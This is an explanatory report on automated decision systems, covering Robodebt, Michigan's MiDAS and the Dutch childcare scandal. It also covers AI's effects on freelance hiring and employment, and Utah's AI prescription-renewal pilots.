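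The department knew about the problem early. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal test in 2014, in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand. Some of these people had underreported their income and did owe money, but a different amount. In a pilot the next year, about 60% of people didn't respond when the department tried to contact them, so their debts would be based on averaging alone.

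Critics later said the program had a 20% error rate, because about 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. That figure greatly understated the errors, because it counted every debt the agency raised as correct, even when the claimant had not replied.

### Five years of warnings

The Department of Human Services made welfare payments and wanted the program, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law. In late 2014 Social Services lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which tied benefits to income in each fortnight. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its proposal. In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved a version that said Human Services would not change how it assessed income.

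The program began that July with staff doing much of the work, and the online system followed a year later. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. That month another employee described the false debts to a journalist. The minister dictated a reply within 15 minutes of hearing about the employee's account, but the reply didn't address the false debts.

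By then the press was criticizing the program heavily, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened an inquiry. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then sent it with a false explanation. His April 2017 report accepted that the program complied with the law, and both departments kept citing the report in their defense.

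Individual appeals didn't stop the program either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question into open court, but Human Services didn't file one. The tribunal didn't publish decisions of this kind, so other claimants had no way to learn of the ruling, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

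The government found Federal Court cases harder to contain. One claimant, Masterton, sued in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. Deanna Amato sued in June. The government tried to avoid a ruling in both cases, but in September its Solicitor-General advised that the method was unlawful. The minister announced on November 19 that averaging alone would no longer be enough to raise a debt. The court made an order to the same effect in Amato's case, with the government's consent.

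A Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the program raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government repaid A$746 million to around 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the program to save A$4.77 billion, but the program saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. These figures don't measure the distress people suffered. Two mothers told the Commission about sons caught up in the program who had died by suicide.

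Compensation has taken even longer. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* summarizes the first class action settlement, which the court approved in June 2021. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. People who asked for an individual assessment can expect their money from mid-2028, 13 years after the program began.

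The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues in another department in 2015 and one by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission didn't refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in criminal court.

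### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, a $47 million system that went further than Robodebt by also deciding whether people had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of the cases that MiDAS had decided automatically and concluded that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. At least 20,000 people were falsely accused, according to the Associated Press (2017), and some were fined tens of thousands of dollars.

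Robodebt's averaging was a bad method even when the data were correct, but in Michigan part of the problem was missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records obtained by the Detroit Free Press. They show that a fault in importing data often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. The system ran for nearly two years without active human oversight.

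Outsiders did much to force the correction. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) recounts a year of reports by the station on people the system had wrongly accused. In the fall of 2015, the agency said employees would start checking the system's findings. A critical state audit followed in April 2016, and Congressman Sander Levin requested the review that produced the 93% figure that December. The agency's head lost her post in January 2017. By August, almost four years after the first false accusations, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

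### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Software played a smaller part in the Netherlands, where the tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the cost, and it considered dual nationality suspicious, as NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) explains.

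The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" rule that turned small errors into large debts. For example, a family that received an allowance of €10,000 but couldn't prove it had paid the last €100 of its own contribution would have to repay all €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would reclaim only a small part. If the authority also decided that the parents had acted with malice or gross negligence, they couldn't pay in installments. The authority sometimes acted against whole groups of parents, accepting the risk that some had obeyed the law.

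The courts upheld the rule until October 2019, and the inquiry blamed them for applying the law more harshly than its text required. The National Ombudsman had warned about the government's fraud policy since 2010. His 2017 report on the childcare cases covered several hundred families. By early 2021, when the Dutch government resigned over the affair, the estimated number of victims had risen to at least 10,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). By the end of 2025 the state had recognized 43,753 victims.

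That last figure comes from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to members of parliament. The government had spent about €6.9 billion on putting things right, and the average victim received about €40,400 after a full assessment. But 8,703 objections were still open. Judges had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines, nearly four in five.

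### Why correction took so long

Because a benefits agency has no competitor, claimants can't punish it by leaving. The agency even saves money when someone gives up on a claim, so it may gain from being unpleasant.

Errors against claimants also improve an agency's budget, at least for a while. Suppose an agency raises 100 false debts of A$2,000 each, five people appeal, and all five win. The agency gives up A$10,000 and can still collect A$190,000, and nothing in its accounts shows that the other 95 debts are false. An overpayment does look like waste, and Robodebt existed to search for overpayments. Its final loss of A$565 million shows that errors against claimants can become very expensive, but only after someone wins a ruling that applies to everyone.

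Claimants also could not easily discover that others had the same problem. Everybody in the stock market could see a share trading for a penny, but a false debt arrived in a private letter, and the recipient might assume that she had made a mistake herself. Journalists and campaigners were important largely because they brought these cases together.

Elections had a limited effect on these programs. Australians voted in May 2019, more than two years after the press had exposed Robodebt, and re-elected the government that ran it. That government ended income averaging six months later because of its lawyers' advice. The Labor Party promised a Royal Commission before it won the 2022 election, so voters helped bring about the public inquiry, but the program had already closed. In the Netherlands, Mark Rutte's party won the election two months after his government resigned, and he remained prime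 minister. An election decides many questions at once, and most voters had never received one of these letters.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because human staff can refuse to do harm. Robodebt gives this some support. Under the old method, an officer had to look at each case, and one who saw that a woman had been out of work for six months would have had little reason to attribute earnings to her for that period. The automated method removed most of these occasions for staff to doubt a result. Some staff still objected to the program as a whole, but the managers who heard them could keep sending letters without their agreement.

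The Dutch affair fits this account less easily, because officials, ministers and judges took part throughout, and for years most of them applied the rule. Human involvement evidently protects people only if those involved have the information, authority and willingness to object.

### Mistakes by human officials

These failures cannot be blamed on software alone. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes one speaker's view of the Dutch decisions: "They were not automated decisions. Someone purposefully made that decision." In Australia, too, people chose to use averaging, hid the legal advice and defended the results. A person who has to apply a bad rule will produce much the same result as a program. From early 2017 the Australian department required a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging, yet the false debts continued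 for more than two years.

Michigan's reviews allow a rough comparison between people and software. After the first review, the state examined about 28,000 more fraud findings from the same period, apparently ones in which staff had taken some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had checked so far that year. That is about half the 93% rate for automatic decisions, but still very high. Nobody assigned cases to staff or software at random, so the difference may partly come from the kinds of cases each handled. The staff were also working with MiDAS, and their error rate might have been lower without it.

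People have also made many mistakes in repairing the damage. The Dutch compensation agency uses personal caseworkers, but its quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognized as victims, about a third of all recognized victims. A minister's letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch official publications site, acknowledges that the government also faces questions about press reports that it has paid some parents too much.

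Automation can also help people get benefits they would otherwise miss. American school districts match their enrollment lists against food-assistance records and register the children they find for free school meals. Parents don't have to fill in a form, so a family can't lose the meals by forgetting it or making a mistake. Like Robodebt, this method compares one government database with another, but here a match gives people a benefit. If a match is wrong, the state pays for a few lunches it didn't owe, and the family doesn't have to prove anything.

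Another advantage of automation is that a program treats the same payslip the same way every time, while two officers may treat it differently. This removes a source of unfairness if the rule is sound, but a wrong rule produces the same error in every case, including some that a group of officers would probably have got right. Once somebody has proved the first error, the rest are easier to find and reverse because they are consistent, which is how Australia could identify hundreds of thousands of people for refunds.

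### Newer AI and its safeguards

Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26, and the Dutch and Michigan systems relied on fixed rules or risk scores. Today's AI models could avoid some of these systems' mistakes. A model that can read payslips and ask a claimant about a gap in her employment would have less need for averaging. But a claimant would struggle to check a judgment that a model reached from hundreds of documents, whereas anyone could show with simple arithmetic that Robodebt's averaging was wrong. The Commission warned that more complex AI could cause worse failures because it works at greater speed and scale and makes errors harder to trace.

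In January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older and some disabled people, began WISeR, a six-year trial in six states. Private companies in the trial use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare pays for them. The protections are stronger than most people had under Robodebt, because a licensed clinician must make any recommendation to refuse a request and doctors can resubmit refused requests.

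The payment arrangement is more worrying, because the companies receive a share of what Medicare saves when they stop unnecessary care. Robodebt's debt collectors had a similar incentive, since they earned a commission on what they recovered. A wrongful refusal can look like a saving unless somebody challenges it, so an evaluation that reported only the money saved would count some of the harm as success. To measure the error rate, Medicare would need independent clinicians to review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

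The Commission's recommendations deal mostly with openness and appeal. It proposed that agencies tell people in plain language when they use automation, offer a clear path to review, and publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body would be most useful if it could suspend a faulty system for everyone, because Robodebt continued for years while individual claimants were winning their appeals.

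## Hiring and freelance work: online platforms and the wider labor market

Freelance sites are the part of the labor market that most resembles the web. Posting a job, bidding for it or sending a cover letter takes little time or money, and many jobs last only hours or days. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed these sites within months, while any effect on ordinary employment has been smaller and harder to detect.

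### What a cover letter used to show

On Freelancer.com, an employer describes a task, such as building a website, and workers answer with a price, called a bid, and a short letter. Employers used to care a lot about these letters, even though most took less than two minutes to write. The economist Michael Spence explained this kind of behavior in 1973 with his theory of signalling, which says that an action can reveal a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have that quality.

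Suppose two programmers would each earn $100 from a job. A letter that discusses the task in detail raises the chance of getting the job from 2% to 5%, so it is worth $3. The better programmer understands the task quickly and can write the letter in time worth $2. The weaker one would need time worth $5, so he sends a standard letter instead. The employer can't observe their ability, but she can infer it from the letters. Once an AI model can write a detailed letter for a few cents, both programmers send one, and she can no longer infer their ability from the letters.

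In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert looked for this pattern in about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an AI model score letters on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the task. A letter nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, a cover letter that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her bid by $26, when winning bids averaged $113. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference in score was worth about $15 and no longer predicted successful completion. The average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to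 63. Employers seem to have turned to track records, because the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in the site's reputation score rose from $28 to $46.

To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the letters. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fall by 5%. More able workers tend to need higher pay, so they get fewer jobs when employers have little besides price to compare. Profiles and reputations are a poor substitute for letters because they explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

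Real letters still had some value in 2024, so the actual effect by then was probably smaller. But the simulation also suggests that the market may be slow to correct itself. Lower wages roughly offset employers' losses from weaker hires, so employers have little reason to demand a remedy, and good programmers who miss out on jobs this way cannot tell that it has happened.

An individual worker can still gain from AI. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to Freelancer.com's letter-writing tool made employers more likely to respond, and that weaker writers improved their letters most. Part of that advantage presumably disappears when everyone has one.

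Recruiters may also adapt. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weak cover letters without bringing applicants more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants used AI placed more value on good letters written without it. This adaptation helps only if recruiters can tell which letters those are, and officials reading comments in public consultations face the same difficulty.

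### A field experiment with AI interviewers

AI has also taken over interviewing, a later step in hiring, with better results for applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible and randomly assigned, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems. The main results compare the 53,660 applicants assigned to either a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. The rest could choose between the two, and 78% of them chose the AI.

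The agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters. A recruiter then reviewed each interview and the applicant's scores on a test of language and analytical skills, and decided whether to make an offer.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants interviewed by AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by people. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. In the revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. About 60% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*.

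Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result mainly to consistency. The AI covered more of the required topics on average and drew out more of the information that recruiters use to judge applicants. Applicants also reported gender discrimination about half as often (3.3% compared with 6%).

About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, so the firm lost some of the labor it had saved. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which gives him some interest in the technology's success. It is unclear whether the gain would last if every employer used AI interviews, because the number of customer service jobs depends on how many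 staff companies need. Better interviews might only change who gets those jobs.

Still, the experiment is good evidence that an automated step can serve the people who go through it. It probably mattered that, unlike in Robodebt, a person with the authority to decide looked at every case, and the firm judged its success partly by whether the people it hired started work and stayed.

### Freelance demand since ChatGPT

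One of the largest early studies of freelance demand, by Demirci and colleagues, covered 1.4 million job posts on a major platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, posts for jobs that AI could easily automate fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews this research, reports a similar 17% fall in posts for image creation.

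The effect on individual freelancers looked much smaller. Another early study, described in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, found that freelancers in exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less. These figures are compatible with the 21% fall in job posts, because some posts never lead to a hire and some of the lost work would have gone to newcomers.

These studies cover the first year or so of ChatGPT. The latest evidence is *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, another large freelance site. It compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients ask freelancers to do. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork job posts. In the two years after early 2023, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.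 Video and animation, which people rarely use ChatGPT for, rose to 10% of posts in the first half of 2026.

ChatGPT use is an imperfect guide to where freelancers lost share. In only 43 of the 63 kinds of work compared did they lose share where use was relatively high or gain it where use was relatively low. They gained share in six others despite relatively high use, and lost it in the remaining 14 despite relatively low use. Web development lost the most between early 2025 and early 2026, although it accounts for less than 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations. That figure may be low partly because people who build websites with AI often use specialized coding tools instead.

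Some freelancers benefit, as posts that involve AI have fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same line of work and month. OpenAI and Upwork both gain if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers, but Upwork's accounts also show growth in some work and decline in other work. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the site had 4% fewer active clients than a year earlier. Clients' total spending on the site fell 3.6%, although spending per client rose 5%. Simple assignments were disappearing faster than the company had expected, while larger projects grew.

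Data from companies' expense accounts suggest a much steeper decline. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied thousands of businesses that manage their spending through the financial technology company Ramp, his employer. Freelance sites' share of these businesses' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. The rise is more than five times as large as the fall, so most of the money spent on AI can't have come from freelancers. Part of the fall may have causes other than AI, because the comparison starts a year before ChatGPT's release. A later Ramp update, *What the jobs report won't show*, reports that 58.5% of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped by early 2026, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have stopped anyway. Upwork's small decline suggests that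 Ramp's customers aren't typical.

AI also seems to be changing which freelancers get the remaining work. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) analyzed 2.26 million Upwork contracts up to March 2026 to test how well a worker's profile and hourly rate predicted the number of contracts she got. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, skills, education and reputation together became about 7.8% less important after ChatGPT's release, relative to unexposed work, and price became about 1.1% more important. These effects are modest but were still growing at the end of the period.

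Siddiq and Zhang argue that AI makes freelancers' output more similar, so clients see less reason to pay for the best. Galdin and Silbert argue that clients still want the best freelancers but can no longer identify them. Under both explanations, cheaper workers should win more jobs, as they did on Upwork. The quality of the work would suffer if clients were choosing weaker workers by mistake, but not if AI had really closed the gap between freelancers. The evidence on reputation is also mixed, since reputation became more valuable in Freelancer.com's coding jobs. The Freelancer.com study ended in 2024, though, and Siddiq and Zhang's covers many more kinds of work.

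### Employment and young workers

For ordinary employees, the most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They see no widespread job loss, since employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations.

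Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Between 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, a shortfall of 19%. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

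Firms reduced their number of young employees mostly by hiring fewer of them, rather than by dismissing more. A firm can shrink this age group quickly without any layoffs because everyone in it soon turns 26. For example, a firm with ten employees of each age from 22 to 25 loses ten from the group every year and replaces them by hiring ten 22-year-olds. If it hires only seven a year, after three years it has 31 young employees instead of 40.

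Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education the occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. AI is therefore a plausible cause, but its share of the 19% is unknown.

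Evidence from Denmark weakens the case against AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By December 2024, workers who used chatbots had fared about the same as similar workers who didn't. The data rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had also declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

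This is strong evidence against the idea that firms stop hiring young people once they adopt AI. But comparing firms that have adopted AI with those that haven't can miss effects on both groups, such as firms delaying hiring because they expect AI to improve. The data also end in 2024, before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents.

Work had changed more than pay. Most chatbot users in Denmark spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and those who had changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers did.

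The latest American figures show little hiring and few dismissals. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The bank also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above their trend. By these counts, the AI boom has added more construction jobs than companies say AI has eliminated.

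Companies' explanations for layoffs aren't very reliable, because blaming AI can sound better than admitting to weak sales. More importantly, a count of layoffs leaves out people who were never hired. A 23-year-old who would have found a customer service job in 2022 but can't find one now is included in the 19%, but not in Goldman's figure.

A large gap for young workers also need not show up in total employment. If young people in exposed occupations made up 3% of all employees, a 19% shortfall among them would lower the total by less than 0.6%. Growth of 6% elsewhere would more than offset that. The falls on freelance sites are even harder to see in national figures, because many freelancers also have another job and losing a project doesn't make them unemployed.

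### Why employees are harder to replace than freelancers

Part of the difference is contractual. A freelance job ends when the work is done, so a client who wants to use AI next time only has to stop posting jobs. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out that this involves no severance pay or personnel department. An employee's contract continues until someone ends it, so the cheapest way for a firm to cut staff is to leave vacancies unfilled.

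But dismissal costs can't be the whole explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard say hiring and firing are about as cheap in Denmark as in the United States, yet Danish employers that promoted chatbots didn't reduce their staff.

Employers also know much more about their employees than clients on freelance platforms know about applicants. Over 99.9% of the applications that Galdin and Silbert studied came from people who had never worked for the client, which is why a 90-word letter could be worth $26. A manager who has worked with someone for three years can judge her ability without a letter, so AI writing doesn't affect that judgment. It does affect people applying for their first job, who have little to show except written applications.

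Experience seems to protect employees more than it protects freelancers. On Upwork, the advantage of a strong profile shrank in work exposed to AI, while in ADP's data older workers in exposed jobs have kept pace with their peers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace written knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Experienced employees also know things about their own firm that no profile could list, such as which customers pay late, and this may help explain the difference.

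Tasks are harder to separate when people work in teams. A client can buy a logo from a freelancer or an AI model without changing anything else in the business. A designer on the staff may also explain the product to the sales team, train a junior colleague and notice that a label breaks the law. If AI produces the logos, somebody still has to do that other work. Chin and colleagues cite economic theory that AI can separate a task from a job when the task is weakly linked to the others, but that strong links can keep the job whole.

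These protections apply mainly to people who already have jobs. Switching costs also favor employees over applicants, who have no position to keep, because firms have little reason to replace employees who are reluctant to leave. Licensed occupations have legal protection as well. The web is therefore a better guide to hiring, especially for first jobs and short projects, than to what happens to established employees.

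### Wages as spending power

Wages are also most people's main source of spending money, so when a company replaces an employee with software, the businesses where she used to shop may lose a customer. A recipe site loses a few cents when a reader gets an answer from Google instead, but the reader's income doesn't change.

In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 companies each pay their workers $1 million a year, and the workers spend 90% of it, divided equally among all the companies. If one company replaces its workers with software that costs $200,000, it saves $800,000. Its former workers stop spending $900,000, but only $900 of that would have come back to the company. If all 1,000 companies do the same, each loses $900,000 in sales, more than it saved. Each company still has little reason to hold back, because almost all of the sales lost through its decision are lost by other companies.

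The example leaves out the savings, which go to the companies' owners and software suppliers. They may spend or invest the money, and competition may turn some of the savings into lower prices. Total demand therefore might not fall. But the former workers would have much less to spend, so companies would produce less of what they used to buy and more of what owners and suppliers want, unless the workers owned shares or the government taxed the gains and paid them an income. Automated stock trading had no comparable effect, because investors kept their shares when programs took over the trading.

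So far there is little evidence of this in total employment or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have changed how many young people they employ but not base pay. The loss of spending power therefore falls mostly on people who didn't get a job, and many of them can rely on their parents for a while.

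## Licensed and physical work: prescriptions and driverless taxis

Sending a program to read a web page costs a fraction of a cent, and usually nobody has to approve it. Renewing a prescription takes a licence, and carrying a passenger across a city takes a permit and a car. Software can now do much of both jobs, so the remaining delay in automating them comes partly from the need for licences, permits and cars.

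A little over a fifth of employed Americans have an occupational licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey. The share who need one for their current job is somewhat lower, because some people keep licences they don't use. Licences are most common in health care, where more than two-thirds of practitioners have one, and rare among programmers. Most jobs therefore have no licensing barrier, but other rules can also exclude software. United Airlines, for example, cites aviation regulations as a reason for refusing bookings by outside agents.

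### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

When a prescription runs out of refills, a pharmacist generally can't supply more until a licensed prescriber renews it. In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let software from the health technology company Doctronic renew prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend certain rules for companies that want to test AI, set the terms in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties had signed the agreement in October 2025.

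A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent lab tests and whether the drug is working. If her answers fit the medical guidelines, the software can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose. It can renew about 190 drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners but not controlled substances or injections. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a fee of $4 per renewal.

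The software must refer a case to a doctor if the case is complex or the information conflicts. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point. The agreement requires doctors to check the software's decisions in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the doctor reviews it afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

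AI has not yet renewed prescriptions without a doctor, although early press reports described it doing so. Ten months after the program was announced, it was still in its first phase and a licensed practitioner authorized every request, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

A patient harmed by a renewal can still sue Doctronic. Utah has only agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company, or against a clinician just for being the named prescriber. Doctronic must cover claims against the state offices involved, and its malpractice insurance holds the software to a physician's standard. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

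Part of the difficulty is that American liability law usually assumes that a doctor stands between a product and the patient. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains that when a patient claims a drug or device maker failed to warn her, the company can often defeat the claim by showing that it warned her doctor. This defense makes little sense if no doctor sees the case. A court might also have to decide whether the software's mistake was malpractice or a product defect.

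### Agreement between the software and doctors

In May, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarizes. For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals and referred the other 280 to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the other 65. After a second doctor reviewed those 65, about 22 remained that neither doctor considered appropriate on the information available. Doctors thought 87 of the 280 referrals were overly cautious.

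These figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review. The reviewers also judged each case from what the software had collected, so they could easily miss a symptom that its questions didn't cover. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits either.

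An error rate that is harmless in the first phase could matter in the third. If 3% of 10,000 renewals were doubtful, that would be 300 patients, and checking a 5% to 10% sample would find only 15 to 30 of them.

### Whom a licence protects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in April it asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, without which patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians similarly argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

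According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the software may ask more questions than a busy doctor does. All or part of every Utah county but five is short of primary care doctors, so some patients would get no renewal without the software. A fair test would therefore compare the health of patients who can use the software with that of similar patients who can't, including those who run out of medicine.

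The general argument for licensing prescribers is that patients can't easily judge their competence and may not survive a mistake. A licence also makes a particular person responsible, and she can refuse to sign a prescription. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of refusal to disappear when software replaces staff.

Critics of licensing argue that it also protects people who already have licences. A 2015 White House report cited estimates that licensing raises the prices of services by 3% to 16%, and the people who set the requirements often benefit from them. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to the board. All 11 people who signed the Utah board's letter are physicians or physician assistants. That doesn't make their medical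 argument wrong, and Doctronic has a financial interest too.

The state refused to suspend the program. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was already reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The state later dropped two drugs from the list and set up a joint working group with the board, so the protest did have some effect.

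### New prescriptions, other states and federal agencies

In October 2026 Utah went further and allowed an app from Nolla Health to issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. The app scores photographs of the patient's face and picks one of eight treatments. It costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). This time the company met the licensing board beforehand, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

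Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the conditions for reducing review. The app must match the doctors' prescribing decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a case in which a patient shouldn't get the drug. This standard seems reasonable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but a 5% disagreement rate would be more worrying for blood thinners.

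Other states differ widely. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, but that California has passed a law barring AI from performing licensed clinical functions on its own. In Pennsylvania, the medical board filed a complaint against the company behind a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it won't intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a House bill that would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorized it and the FDA approved it. A draft Senate bill would divide federal oversight of health AI between two agencies and create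 a way to pay for it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). Medicare has separately proposed a payment category for software that performs medical services. Payment could matter as much as legal permission, because hospitals have little reason to adopt a tool if nobody pays for its use.

### Eleven years from road tests to driverless rides

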